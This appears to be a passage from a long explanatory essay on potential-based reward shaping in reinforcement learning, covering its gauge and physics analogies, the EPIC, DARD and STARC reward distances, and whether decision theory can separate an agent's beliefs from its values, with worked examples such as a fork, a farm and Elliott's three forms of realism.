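If Φ is 10 on the middle state of the left path and 0 everywhere else, the step into that state gains 9 and the step out of it loses 10. The rewards on the left path become 9 and then 0, and its return is still 9. Judging by the original rewards, the system values leaving the left middle state, since it receives 10 on the way out, whereas judging by the shaped rewards, it values reaching that state. If the view is right, these are two descriptions of one objective, and it makes no sense to ask which is correct.

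A more drastic choice is to set Φ in each state to the highest return the system can get from there, which is 9 at the fork, 10 at the left middle state and 0 elsewhere. The rewards on the left path are then all 0, and those on the right path are −4 and then 0. Described this way, the system's only objective seems to be to avoid a mistake. *Reward Shaping* points out that this choice of potential always makes the value of every state zero.

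| Potential | Left path pays | Right path pays | Returns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0, then 10 | 5, then 0 | 9 and 5 | 4 |
| 10 on the left middle state | 9, then 0 | 5, then 0 | 9 and 5 | 4 |
| Highest return available from each state | 0, then 0 | −4, then 0 | 0 and −4 | 4 |

The gap of 4 between the paths is the same for every choice of potential, but it depends on the unit, since doubling all the rewards makes it 8. We can get a number that depends on neither by adding a third path, with rewards of 7 and then 0. The left path beats the right one by 4 and the third path beats the right one by 2, so the first gap is twice the second, and this ratio stays the same after any shaping or rescaling. The ratio means that a policy of choosing between left and right by tossing a fair coin has the same expected return as taking the third path, which is 7 with these rewards.

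The returns from a given starting state thus behave like von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) draw the same parallel in *STARC* but add that it isn't exact. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks all lotteries over outcomes, but a given environment may have lotteries over courses of events that no policy can produce.

The example depends on what happens after the second step. Suppose the two paths ended in different states, and we set Φ to −10 on the one at the end of the left path. If the task stops there, nothing cancels the final term of the sum. The left path's return falls by 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, to 0.9, and the right path becomes better. If the system instead stays in its final state forever, each further step adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 before discounting. After discounting, these steps total 8.1, which exactly offsets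 the loss. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues model the end of a task as a state that leads only to itself.

An unbounded potential can also change the best policy. For example, a system might start at zero on the number line and only be able to move outwards, one whole number at a time. If it earns 1 for each step right and nothing for each step left, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 10 for going right and 0 for going left. These rewards still fit the shaping formula, with a potential Φ that grows just fast enough to undo the discounting: Φ(n) = 10 × (1/0.9)ⁿ − 10 for positive n and 0 elsewhere.

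### Why only shaping will do

The view also depends on the theorem's converse, that no other transformations always leave the best policies unchanged. If there were others, even fewer features of a reward function would count as factual, and nobody would know which.

Suppose we can add a term F(s, a, s′) to any reward function, in any environment, without changing which policies are best. All policies are equally good under a reward function that is 0 everywhere, so they must also be equally good under F alone. Now consider any two courses of events that begin in the same state, in an environment where the system can bring about either one with certainty. Since all policies are equally good there, both courses earn the same return. The return under F therefore depends only on the starting state, and we can write it as −Φ(s). This return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the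 next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the converse on the assumption that any action might lead from any state to any other. We usually know more about the environment than that. For example, a robot on a grid of squares cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved that ruling out such jumps usually doesn't make any other changes to the reward harmless. Their proof assumes only that whenever the system could move from a state to either of two next states, there are two different actions, one that could lead to each. So if an engineer knows that the robot moves on a grid, but not where the walls are or how reliable the motors are, shaping is still the only change she can be sure is harmless. With complete knowledge of the environment, she has more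 options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out which changes preserve the best policies in a given task.

All these results concern the best policies, and a system that is still learning doesn't follow one. Engineers use shaping because it can improve learning, so for a learner the original and shaped rewards are not equivalent. Even so, the potential need not be part of the reward. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that it can instead be added to the learner's initial Q-values, which are its starting estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with each state's potential added to its Q-values there. The two make the same updates throughout learning,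 and for a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

At the fork, the first learner earns 9 for stepping into the left middle state and starts with all its estimates at 0. The second earns 0 for that step but starts with an estimate of 10 for going on from there. That 10 comes one step later, so it is worth 9 after discounting, and both learners raise their estimates for going left by the same amount. From a complete record of their learning, we could therefore infer only the combination of reward and initial expectations, not how the potential is divided between them. Two learners that start with the same expectations do learn differently if only one gets shaped rewards, so anyone who counts learning as part of behaviour needs a narrower notion of equivalence.

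### Shaping as a gradient, and the gap as a curl

The word "potential" comes from physics. When a hiker climbs a hill, the work done against gravity depends only on the starting and ending heights, not on the route. Physicists call such a force conservative and describe it as the gradient of a potential. Jenner and colleagues made this analogy formal. They draw states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them, and define the gradient of Φ along an arrow from s to s′ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The return, which is the discounted sum of rewards along a route, serves as the line integral of the reward function. They call a reward function conservative if all infinite routes from the same state have the same return, and they prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

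The curl measures how far a field is from being conservative. Jenner and colleagues define it on "diamonds", pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end states. The curl on a diamond is the return along one route minus the return along the other. The two routes from the fork form a diamond with a curl of 9 − 5 = 4. Shaping adds the same amount to both routes, so it never changes the curl, just as a change of gauge never changes the sum of the vector potential around a closed loop.

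If any two steps out of the same state can be completed to form a diamond, then a reward function with zero curl on every diamond is pure shaping. It follows that two reward functions with the same curl everywhere differ only by shaping, because their difference has zero curl. The fork satisfies this condition. It has five rewards, two on each path and one for staying in the final state, and the number 4 determines everything about them that shaping cannot change. If we also allow rescaling, the 4 can change too, and the only remaining fact is that the left path is better than the right.

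The number line fails the condition. A system that steps right from zero and one that steps left never meet again, so their paths form no diamond on which to compare them. The curl is therefore zero everywhere by default, even though the returns are 10 and 0. Ordinary vector calculus has the same difficulty with regions that contain a hole, like the ring around Aharonov and Bohm's coil.

Jenner and colleagues also compare shaping with a gauge transformation in classical mechanics. There, a function called the Lagrangian assigns a number to each combination of position, velocity and time. Adding up these numbers over a motion gives the action (unrelated to the actions of a reinforcement learner). A physical system follows a path whose action is stationary, which means that, to a first approximation, a tiny change in the path between two fixed endpoints doesn't change the action. If we add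 the rate of change of some function Φ of position and time to the Lagrangian, the action changes by Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. This difference is the same for every path between those endpoints, so the system moves as before.

| Mechanics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Configuration space (all possible positions) | State space |
| Evolution of the physical system | Optimal course of events |
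| Lagrangian | Reward function |
| Action | Return |
| Gauge transformation | Potential shaping |

In mechanics, Φ may depend on time as well as position. If the potential in reward shaping does too, the shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), and the sum telescopes as before. Devlin and Kudenko found this version in 2012, and Jenner and colleagues derive it from the analogy with mechanics, along with an older version in which the potential also depends on the system's actions. Allowing the potential to change with time makes more of the differences between reward functions conventional. A reward function that changes over time may be equivalent to one that never changes, so a change in the rewards does not by itself show that the system's objective is changing.

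### One reward from each class

An entire equivalence class is awkward to work with, so it is useful to pick one member by a rule, as in gauge fixing. Jenner and colleagues choose the reward function with zero divergence. To find the divergence at a state, add up the rewards for all steps out of it, subtract γ times the rewards for all steps into it, and apply weights:

(div R)(s) = [Σ_out w·R − γ Σ_in w·R] / ν(s)

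Here w is a positive weight for each transition and ν a positive weight for each state. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function is the sum of a gradient and a divergence-free reward function, and that each shaping class contains exactly one divergence-free reward function. This function has the smallest weighted sum of squares in its class, so one can think of it as the reward function with all unnecessary shaping removed.

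The divergence-free reward function is unique only once somebody has chosen the weights, so it should not be treated as the system's real reward function. At the fork, with equal weights, it gives about 1.10 and then 0.99 on the left path and the negatives of these on the right, so the returns are 2 and −2. If the two steps on the left have three times the weight of the others, it gives about 0.55 and 0.50 on the left and −1.66 and −1.49 on the right, so the returns are 1 and −3. The gap is 4 both times, but only the equal weights make it look as if the system likes the left path exactly as much as it dislikes the right one. The state weights make no difference here because they only divide a sum that is already zero.

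Using plain sums without weights implicitly chooses equal weights. Jenner and colleagues accept that this is a fairly natural choice when there are finitely many states, but with a continuous range of states, what counts as "equal" depends on how we label them. For example, giving equal weight to all speeds of a car is different from giving equal weight to all values of its kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed. One could instead weight each transition by how often the system makes it. Those weights would be factual, but they would depend on the system's behavior and surroundings, so the canonical reward would change whenever these did.

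### Distances between rewards

Researchers can use canonical rewards to check whether a learned reward function is close to the intended one. Skalse and colleagues point out that comparing the two number by number can be badly misleading. Multiplying a reward function by a million moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny numbers is very close to its own negative, even though the negative reverses the ranking of all policies. Researchers instead want a pseudometric, a measure of distance that can be zero for two different functions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls pseudometrics ideal because they can identify reward functions that have different numbers but are equivalent.

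Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It starts by replacing each reward function with a canonical one:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first reward on the right-hand side goes down and the term −R(s, A, S′) goes up by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ cancels a change in the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes constants. The second stage removes differences of scale by computing the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a range of transitions, and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. Equivalent reward functions have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites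 1.

Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would remain valid if the environment changed, so EPIC ignores the transition dynamics and includes even transitions that are impossible in the current environment. To use it at the fork, we would have to supply a reward for jumping directly from the left middle state to the right one. A learned reward function will output a number for such a jump even though it wasn't trained on any. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for relying on these inaccurate values and introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses the known dynamics to draw the random states.

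DARD only partly solves the problem. Skalse and colleagues describe three states in a ring, where every action moves the system to the next state. Two reward functions that are zero on all possible transitions but differ on impossible ones give every policy zero reward, yet the DARD distance between them is greater than zero. DARD's canonical reward also may not belong to the same shaping class as the original reward function.

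Skalse and colleagues propose an alternative, a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way in one given environment. This condition covers more pairs than shaping and rescaling do. The cleaning robot's door opens eight times in ten, and the robot earns 0 for trying it. If it instead earned 3 each time it got through and −12 each time it failed, the average would still be 0, so the ranking of policies wouldn't change and the STARC distance would be zero. But if somebody repaired the door, a robot with these new rewards would do best to go back and forth between the rooms for ever and never clean anything. The difference between the two reward functions is therefore factual on the strict notion of equivalence, which covers all environments, but conventional relative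 to the environment with the sticking door.

Computing a STARC distance involves picking a canonical version of each reward, dividing it by a measure of its size, and measuring how far apart the results are. One way to pick the canonical version uses an arbitrary fixed policy. It takes the original reward, subtracts the policy's expected return starting from the current state, adds the discounted expected return starting from the next state, and averages over where the action might lead. At the fork, if the fixed policy is to toss a coin, the first step is worth 2 on the left and −2 on the right, and the second steps are worth 0. If the fixed policy is always to go left, the first step is worth 0 on the left and −4 on the right. The canonical reward therefore again depends on a choice unrelated to the system's objective.

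The choices matter less for the distance itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. Regret here is the loss under one reward function from switching to a policy that is rated at least as high under the other, divided by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. They also prove that for any two distances with both bounds, each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. Whether the distance is zero is therefore a fact, given the environment, but its exact size is partly conventional.

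EPIC has a weaker guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the best policy for the wrong reward function is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and K is larger the more poorly the chosen transitions cover those that the system actually makes. For the cleaning robot, with two states, two actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 8. The bound is then 1,280 times the distance times the size of the rewards. The robot's return can never vary by more than 20, so the bound is informative only for distances of around a hundredth or less. Skalse and colleagues object that ‖R‖₂ is the wrong yardstick, and the fork shows why. With a potential of 1,000 on the left middle state, the left path pays 900 and then −990. The numbers are huge, but the most the system can lose by a bad choice is still 4. In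 other words, the bound depends on a feature of the reward function that shaping changes.

EPIC's bound, unlike STARC's, applies in every environment. But no distance that general can guarantee that a large distance will mean worse results. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that moves the system to a random state whatever it does. All policies are equally good there, so using the wrong reward function does no harm, however far it is from the right one.

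Skalse and colleagues tested how well each distance correlated with regret on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, with 32 states and 4 actions each. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measures size the same way. Using a different measure of size raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. With the canonical reward that EPIC uses, one such change lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, so a choice that is conventional in principle can leave a distance almost uncorrelated with regret.

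A second experiment used a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. Its states are continuous, so the researchers had to estimate the distances from samples. The true distance between the original reward function and a randomly shaped copy is zero, but the estimate was about 0.9, probably because sampling noise can only add to the total. The estimated distance from the original was 1.26 for a reward function with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. This order is right, but one could not tell from 0.9 alone that the original and its shaped copy were equivalent.

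### Where the physics analogy stops

Jenner and colleagues call the analogy with mechanics far from perfect. Time is continuous in physics, while reinforcement learning usually proceeds in steps, so some results don't carry over easily. One example is the Euler–Lagrange equations, which physicists use to derive a system's motion from its Lagrangian. Discounting also has no counterpart in the usual calculus. It makes a reward ten steps away worth less than the same reward now, so two finite routes between the same states are comparable only if they have the same number of steps. In contrast, the work done against gravity is the same on a long path as on a short one.

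Another difference is that classical mechanics is deterministic, while in reinforcement learning both the environment and the policy can be random, and the system maximises an expected return. Physicists study random motion using non-equilibrium statistical mechanics, which the analogy doesn't cover. The shaping theorem holds with or without randomness, because its proof relies only on a sum whose terms cancel.

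## Whether the division between beliefs and values is itself conventional

Potential shaping changes a reward function but leaves the transition dynamics unchanged. A system that doesn't know the dynamics acts on its beliefs about them, so a full model of the system includes both beliefs and values. Some changes to both leave all of the system's choices the same. So a system that seems to care a great deal about an outcome might just as well care less about it and think it more likely. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact as to which description is correct.

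### Wet years and dry years

Suppose a system decides whether a farm will plant barley or sorghum. Barley yields 8 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while sorghum yields 4 and 5. The system takes wet and dry years to be equally likely and gives each tonne a utility of 1. Barley has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and sorghum has 4.5, so the system plants barley.

Now suppose the system gives a wet year a probability of 0.8 and a dry year 0.2, and that a tonne has a utility of 0.625 in a wet year and 2.5 in a dry one. Barley's expected utility is 0.8 × 8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2 × 2.5 = 5, and sorghum's is again 4.5. Any other crop would also keep its expected utility, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. The system now assigns a dry year a quarter of the probability of a wet one, but assigns each tonne harvested in a dry year four times the utility. This is plausible,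 since grain is scarce in a drought.

Decision theorists call utility state-dependent if the same outcome, here a tonne of grain, has different utilities in different states of the world. The construction works for any probabilities p and utilities u. Take any other probabilities q that give some chance to the same states as p does. Then

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x),

so an agent with beliefs q and utilities [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x) gives every option the same expected utility as before. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that the choices of someone who maximises expected utility tell us nothing about their probabilities, except which states they think possible. We can always describe such a person as thinking all the possible states equally likely.

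The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti thought we could infer people's probabilities from the bets they accept. Baccelli mentions a case with two currencies, due to Mark Schervish and colleagues, in which the same preferences fit two different probabilities. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if a treaty passes and half a dollar if it fails. Someone is indifferent between winning 10 euros if it passes and winning 10 euros if it fails. If a euro matters to her equally either way, she thinks the treaty has a 1/2 probability of passing. But she must also be indifferent between 10 dollars if it passes and 5 dollars if it fails, because those are the same two prizes. If a dollar is what matters to her equally either way, she thinks the probability is 1/3.

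Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms are supposed to lead from preferences to a single set of probabilities. One of them requires, roughly, that replacing an outcome with a better one never makes an option worse. This excludes an agent who prefers more grain in wet years and less in dry ones, but not one who always prefers more and cares about it more in dry years. Both descriptions of the farm satisfy all of Savage's axioms, since the axioms concern only preferences, which are the same in both. Savage's probabilities are unique only among descriptions in which utility doesn't depend on the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this restriction a "convention".

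Choices can reveal more if the agent has some influence over which state occurs. Suppose that cloud seeding costs nothing and raises the chance of a wet year to 0.7, and that the system uses it with some crops and not with others. A rival description has to multiply every probability of a wet year by one number, a, and every probability of a dry year by another, b, because the utilities that make up for the change must be the same for all crops. The new probabilities must also add up to 1 for each crop:

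0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.7a + 0.3b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, which is the original description. Switching to 0.8 and 0.2 means a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, which would give "probabilities" of 1.12 and 0.12 with cloud seeding. Baccelli proves the general result, which requires as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It assumes that utility may vary with the state but not with the option. If utility could also vary with the option, one could rescale each option separately and the problem would return.

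Baccelli also shows that influence isn't necessary for identifying probabilities if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. Some cautious agents have several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Different options are then judged by different probabilities, which the same algebra can identify. But these probabilities may reflect a mixture of belief and dislike of uncertainty, so the result is only a modest success for measuring beliefs by choices.

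### Events as arrows

In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory that allows a different exchange between beliefs and values. Broome (1990) describes it in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The theory uses propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go for a swim", in place of separate states, outcomes and options. Each proposition has a probability P and a utility U, and the agent ranks propositions by utility. The utility of "I go for a swim" is the average utility of the ways the swim could turn out, weighted by their probabilities given that the swim takes place.

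Let P be a proposition's probability and Q its probability times its utility. If two propositions can't both be true, the P and Q of "one or the other" are the sums of their P's and Q's. We can therefore draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with P horizontal and Q vertical, and combine exclusive propositions by adding their arrows. A proposition's utility is the slope of its arrow, Q/P, so the agent prefers arrows with greater slope.

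A linear change of the whole picture has the form

P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP.

It changes the utilities to U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d). Bolker proved that the new picture represents the same preferences if and only if three conditions hold:

- ad − bc is positive, so that the change doesn't reverse the order of the slopes.
- P′ is positive for every proposition (the theory leaves out those with no chance of being true).
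- P′ is 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true.

If c is 0, the probabilities stay as they were and the change is the ordinary one of zero and unit. If c is anything else, the probabilities change too. To see why the ranking survives, subtract one new utility from another:

U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc) · (U(A) − U(B)) / [(cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)].

Everything on the right except U(A) − U(B) is positive, so the difference keeps its sign.

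An agent at a fork in the road might be in either of two worlds. In the left world, the left path leads to a rich city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the right world, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely and hasn't yet decided where to go, so it gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25. We now keep Q fixed and set P′ = P − Q/2.

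| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left world, left path (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left world, right path (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right world, left path (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right world, right path (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| The agent takes the left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| The agent takes the right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

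The agent goes left under both descriptions and ranks all six propositions in the same order. But the new agent thinks the city is half as likely as before and values it twice as much. It also treats its own choice as evidence about which world it is in. Under the original description, the two worlds were equally likely whichever path it took. Under the new one, the left world has a probability of 2/7 if the agent goes left and 2/3 if it goes right.

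How far we can go in this direction depends on the range of the utilities. Here they run from −1 to 1, so c must lie strictly between −1 and 1 to keep every probability positive. If the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the beliefs are unique. Broome points out that nobody has said in intuitive terms what preferences would have to be like for this to happen. The beliefs need not be unique if only the upper limit is missing. For instance, if the utilities never fall below −1/2, we can replace U by U/(1 + U), which is always less than 1, and adjust the probabilities accordingly. So whether an agent's utilities have an upper limit can also depend on how we describe the agent.

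### Imaginary gambles and learning

Savage's theory rules out the change at the fork. It assumes that the agent also has preferences between gambles that attach any outcome to any event, and these preferences constrain its beliefs more. For example, one gamble might lead to the city if a fair coin lands heads and to the bandits if it lands tails, while another leads to the village or the swamp. With the original utilities, both gambles are worth 0 and the agent is indifferent. With the new ones, the first is worth 0.67 and the second 0.13, so it prefers the first. Offering the agent this choice would therefore let us tell the descriptions apart.

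Broome explains that such gambles may be causally impossible. No coin toss can decide which world the agent is already in, so the agent would have to imagine being offered a gamble that it knows nobody can offer. Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that it did without these gambles.

Someone who prefers the new description can also dispute the odds. If we add the coin to the propositions and make the same linear change, the odds of heads are no longer even. They are 1 to 3 given that the agent gets the first gamble, and 3 to 5 given that it gets the second. Both gambles are then worth 0 again. To rule out the new description, we have to insist that the coin stays fair whatever depends on it. This is built into Savage's theory, because the probabilities of the states don't depend on what the agent does.

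Broome's example of twins in a prisoners' dilemma shows why that assumption matters. Each twin does better by acting nasty, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are nice than if both are nasty. They think so alike that they will probably act the same way. Jeffrey's theory ranks "I act nice" above "I act nasty", because one twin's acting nice is evidence that the other will too. Most people object that acting nice doesn't cause the other twin to be nice. Broome replies that the theory makes good sense as a way of valuing propositions, even if it gives bad advice about what to do. An agent that cares only about what its actions cause will treat the odds of the two worlds as fixed when it reaches the fork. For that agent, the two paths are gambles at those odds, and the change of description isn't harmless.

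Jeffrey's theory uses preferences that Savage's leaves out. We could ask the farm system whether it would rather learn that the year will be wet or that it will be dry, with a harvest of one tonne either way. It should be indifferent if its utilities are the same in both states, and prefer the dry year if they are 0.625 for wet and 2.5 for dry. If we also knew its preferences between imaginary gambles on such combinations, with given odds, we could determine both its beliefs and its utilities, apart from the zero and unit of utility. But nobody can offer the system a dry year, so these preferences are hypothetical, and choices alone still don't separate beliefs from values.

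Learning does not settle which beliefs a system has. Suppose a forecast of rain is twice as likely in years that turn out wet as in years that turn out dry. After hearing one, the system that started with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has 2/3 and 1/3 by Bayes' rule, and the one that started with 0.8 and 0.2 has 8/9 and 1/9. Barley is now worth 6 to the first and 5 to the second, and sorghum is worth about 4.33 and 3.61. The second system's figures are all 5/6 of the first's, so both still make the same choices, and no further forecasts will make their choices differ. The Jeffrey–Bolker change also survives learning, because the agent's preference between A and B after learning E depends on how it ranked "A and E" and "B and E" before.

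Learning does help if we add a standard for what a good learner should believe. If half of the years on record were wet, we expect a system that has studied the records to assign a probability of about 0.5 to next year being wet. A system that still assigns 0.8 either learns badly or treats the coming year as unusual. This is a good reason to prefer the first description, and I think it is the reason most people would give. But it assumes that beliefs are the part of the system that should match the records, and so that they are more than a way of summarising its preferences.

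### Constructions and causes

Constructivists instead treat preferences as fundamental and probabilities as constructions that we use to represent patterns in them, as Elliott (2026) defines the view in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Patrick Maher, one of its defenders, wrote that attributions of probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, the two descriptions of the farm record the same facts, as a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer do. A constructivist can still say that the system thinks wet and dry years are equally likely, if everyone has agreed to describe it with utilities that don't depend on the weather.

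Part of the appeal of the behavioural reading is that it ties psychological terms to something we can observe. Economists who follow the revealed-preference method require every such term to correspond to a pattern of choices, although Baccelli notes that a term can do so without being reducible to that pattern. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* offers a different argument for reading preference, utility and probability behaviourally. If we read them as mental causes, we commit ourselves to controversial claims about how people choose, and these claims don't fit much of people's unreflective behaviour or many of their deliberate choices. On this argument, it is better to describe the pattern of choices first and then infer the underlying attitudes from it. Someone who accepts this can still believe that people have real beliefs and desires, but would deny that the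 numbers in decision theory stand for them directly.

Realists hold that the numbers represent something psychological that helps to cause preferences and doesn't reduce to them. Elliott, a realist, suspects that a person's degrees of belief are patterns of connections between neurons, which we identify by their normal role in responding to evidence and guiding behaviour. A realist will say that a farm system that plants barley because it expects rain differs from one that thinks rain less likely but cares more about a wet year's harvest, even if the two always make the same choices. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we cannot use theorems like Savage's to determine what degrees of belief and utilities are.

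I find the constructivist's position hardest to maintain when we explain a system's choices. We ordinarily say that the system planted barley because it expected rain. If that expectation is only a feature of how we summarise its preferences, then the "because" only places one choice in a pattern with others. The realist can take the "because" literally, but has to say what, apart from the system's choices, makes one description of it right.

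### Which numbers could be the beliefs

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a further problem for realists in 2000. Take an agent's probabilities p and replace each with c = 9p + 1, so that they run from 1 to 10. These numbers don't obey the rules of probability. On the farm, wet and dry each get 5.5, but "wet or dry" gets 10, not 11. They still yield the same preferences if, for each event, we multiply c by the utility and subtract the utility once, then add the results. Barley is then worth (5.5 × 8 − 8) + (5.5 × 2 − 2) = 45 and sorghum 40.5, each nine times its usual value. If degrees of belief are real, it is unclear whether the agent's are 0.5 or 5.5, or whether the question makes sense at all.

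In another of Elliott's examples, we raise 10 to the power of each probability, so wet and dry each get about 3.16. We combine exclusive events by multiplying their numbers instead of adding them. Wet and dry together therefore get 3.16 × 3.16, or 10, which is the number for certainty. To value an option, we raise each event's number to the power of the utility it brings and multiply the results. Barley gets 10⁵ and sorghum 10⁴·⁵, so barley is still the better option.

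Another example distorts the probabilities and then corrects the distortion with an attitude to risk. We might square the probabilities, so that wet and dry each have 0.25 instead of 0.5, and say that the agent takes the square root of these numbers when it weighs its options. Barley guarantees 2 tonnes and adds 6 if the year is wet, so its value is 2 + √0.25 × 6 = 5. The last example uses state-dependent utilities.

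Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realism by which of these descriptions they count as saying the same thing as the usual one.

| Description | Numerical realism | Scalar realism | Structural realism | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times each probability | different | same | same | same |
| Nine times each probability, plus one | different | different | same | same |
| Ten to the power of each probability | different | different | same | same |
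| Distorted probabilities with a correcting attitude to risk | different | different | different | same |
| Other probabilities with state-dependent utilities | different | different | different | same |

A numerical realist thinks that at most one set of numbers correctly represents an agent's degrees of belief. Elliott finds this view behind the philosopher Alan Hájek's reply to Zynda that 9p + 1 is not a probability function by the standard definition. That is true, but the rules of probability apply to the numbers. The agent's degrees of belief aren't numbers, and we may be able to represent them in more than one way.

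Everyone accepts that the zero and unit of utility are conventional, because changing them affects no preference. Scalar realists apply the same reasoning to beliefs. We can multiply all the probabilities by 10 without affecting any preference, as long as we keep the utilities and the rule fixed. So only the ratios between degrees of belief are meaningful, as with lengths.

Structural realists, including Elliott, see no reason to hold the rule fixed. When we lay a 2-metre rod end to end with a 3-metre rod, we add the numbers and get 5. We could instead record lengths as powers of 10, give the rods 100 and 1,000, and multiply to get 100,000. Elliott's example is Hooke's law, which Putnam used against alternative geometries. If we change only the numbers for length, the law becomes ugly or false. If we also record forces as powers of 10, the same spring again follows a simple law, in which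 the force is the length raised to the power of the spring's stiffness.

This answers Zynda, who proposed that at most the features shared by all the rival representations are real. Zynda thought that this left only the order of events from more to less likely, as the agent sees them. Elliott objects that when two rods are joined, their lengths in metres are added, but if each length is written as 10 raised to that number, the results are multiplied. The two scales don't share addition, yet it is still a fact that one rod is as long as two others together. The objection also bears on the idea that only what all equivalent reward functions share is factual. One has to translate a claim into each description before asking whether it stays true there. "Rain is twice as likely as snow" is still true in powers of 10, where it becomes "the number for rain is the square of the number for snow".

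Structural realism needs a criterion to stop it from counting every description with the same preferences as equivalent, which would turn it into constructivism. Elliott's compares whole theories, each with its own rule for valuing options and its own limits on which beliefs and utilities are allowed. In the simplest case, two theories have the same structure if we can translate the beliefs of one into the beliefs of the other, and the utilities likewise, so that the following hold:

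- Any permitted beliefs can go with any permitted utilities, in both theories.
- Each translation uses a single one-to-one conversion of numbers. If 0.5 becomes 3.16 for one event, it becomes 3.16 for every event.
- Beliefs and utilities fit a set of preferences in one theory exactly when their translations fit it in the other.

Rewriting probabilities as powers of 10 passes the test, because replacing each probability x with 10ˣ and leaving the utilities alone works for every combination of beliefs and utilities. State-dependent utilities fail, because a utility of 1 for a tonne of grain would have to become 0.625 in a wet year and 2.5 in a dry one, and no single conversion does both.

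The distorted probabilities are less clear-cut. If the attitude to risk is a separate part of the agent's psychology, an agent who has one differs from an agent who is neutral about risk. But one could also regard the distorted numbers and the correction as two components of what the usual theory represents by a single probability. Elliott thinks the description then explains in more detail how the agent's beliefs work, so it still doesn't mean the same as the usual one.

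### What the criterion assumes

According to Elliott, expected utility theory on a realist reading is the claim that beliefs and utilities are independent causal factors that together determine preferences. The first condition requires any equivalent theory to preserve this claim. A constructivist doesn't think beliefs and utilities are causes at all, and so has no reason to accept the condition. It therefore matters whether Elliott's verdicts depend on it.

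When utilities are state-dependent, independent causes for beliefs and values are compatible with either description of the farm. We can translate any utilities by multiplying them by the fixed weights 0.625 and 2.5, and any beliefs by dividing them by the same weights and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, become about 0.90 and 0.10. Neither translation depends on the other, so any beliefs can still go with any utilities, and every preference stays the same.

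The second condition separates them because it requires the same conversion in wet years and dry ones. This brings back Reichenbach's problem of whether a rod keeps its length when we carry it to another town. We can't tell from the system's choices whether a tonne of grain has the same utility in a wet year as in a dry one, because the system never gets to choose between the two years. A follower of Reichenbach would say that we need a coordinative definition before we can compare utilities across states, and that Elliott's criterion adopts the usual one. A realist can answer that utility is a single quantity inside the system, measured on the same scale in wet and dry years. That may be true, but it is a hypothesis about how the system works, and the criterion assumes it.

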